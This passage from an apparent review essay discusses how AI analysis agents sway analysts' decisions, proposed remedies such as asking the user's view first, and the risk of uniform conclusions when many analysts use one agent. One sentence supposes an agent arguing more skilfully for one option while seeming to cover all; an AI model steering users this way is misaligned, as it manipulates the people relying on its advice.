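Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that an agent could ask for the user's view before giving its own. Their trial provides weak evidence that this would help, since the agent's position had an effect of 53 points on analysts who had already taken a side, compared with 72 points overall. But those analysts chose to state a view, and may have known more to begin with. Asking first is a form of cognitive forcing, which reduced over-reliance in earlier experiments on tasks with right answers. Nobody has shown that it works as well with an agent that can respond to the user's view.

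They also suggest that the agent give the best argument for every option. This would remove the imbalance in what the analysts heard, but the trial didn't test it. An agent can argue more skilfully for one option while appearing to cover them all, and a user in a hurry may read only the first argument. The radiologists gained little from a list of five possible diagnoses, which is a reason to test the idea before relying on it.

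An agent could also point out which of its choices depend on values. For example, whether to count every farm equally depends partly on whom the programme should serve, which data cannot settle. Turner proposes giving an agent standing instructions to make such choices explicit and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. Anyone can give an agent such instructions today, but Turner offers no evidence of how well they work. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) studies a related question by measuring people's values and letting them choose between AI advisers that match them in their decisions, their reasons or both. This can show which adviser people prefer, but not whether they examine its advice.

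An agent has to ask users what they value. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read, and agents then traded books for them. An agent's ranking of two books matched its owner's 61% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The market fell short mainly because the agents had too little information about the people they represented. Longer conversations might have helped, but would have taken up some of the time that delegation saves.

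The best evidence for changing how an assistant behaves comes from education. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) cites studies in which students and programmers who delegated everything lost understanding, while other ways of working with AI preserved it. In some of these studies, restricting what the AI would do reversed the harm to learning. The paper argues for prompting people to think early in a task, but notes that few studies measure both how much people think and how good their work is. Unlike a student, whose purpose is to learn, an office worker with a deadline may turn such prompts off.

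Ma and colleagues want agents to deliver work in smaller pieces, with compulsory pauses and a list of what to check, but they haven't tested this design. Having the agent check itself would be easier, but may not be reliable. Only two participants in their sessions tried it, and both finished the task with the circular prediction still in their model.

### Many users with the same adviser

The coin flips made the agent favour different options for different analysts. In ordinary use, its preferences are much more uniform. KIberblick reports that when Herdağdelen and colleagues ran the agent without assigning it a position, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs.

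Suppose 100 analysts work separately on the farm data and, without AI, would split evenly on each of the four analytical decisions. About six would make the same four choices as any given agent. If they all use that agent, and each independently follows it on 86% of decisions, about 55 will make the same four choices as the agent. Their reports will appear to show broad agreement among experts, although much of it comes from one model's choices. If those choices are wrong, the analysts' errors won't cancel out. Asking a colleague to check the work helps little if the colleague uses the same model, just as a co-pilot added little in Skitka's experiment when both crew members could rely on the same aid.

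Repeated runs of an agent reveal some of these shared preferences. Nesta, a British innovation charity, had an AI agent repeat analyses that its own staff had done. In one analysis, the agent always reported effects on individuals when it used one programming language and effects on the whole population when it used another. Neither was wrong, but the agent's choice followed the most popular software in each language instead of the research question. In another, Nesta's staff had found that the data violated the method's core assumptions, but no run of the agent reached that conclusion.

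*150 claude agents same data different results*, an unsigned blog post, describes 150 Claude agents that were asked whether trading volume had changed in the same stock-market data. Some counted shares and found a fall, while others counted dollars and found a rise. But all 150 fitted a straight-line trend, and none used changes from one period to the next, the method 58% of human researchers had used.

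An agent can at least show how much its choices matter. Four decisions with two options each produce 16 versions of the farm analysis, and an agent could run them all and report how many favour extending the programme. The user would then see whether the recommendation depends on an unexamined choice. But if the agent also lists the options, it will leave out any method it never considers. None of the 150 agents' analyses used the method that most human researchers had chosen.
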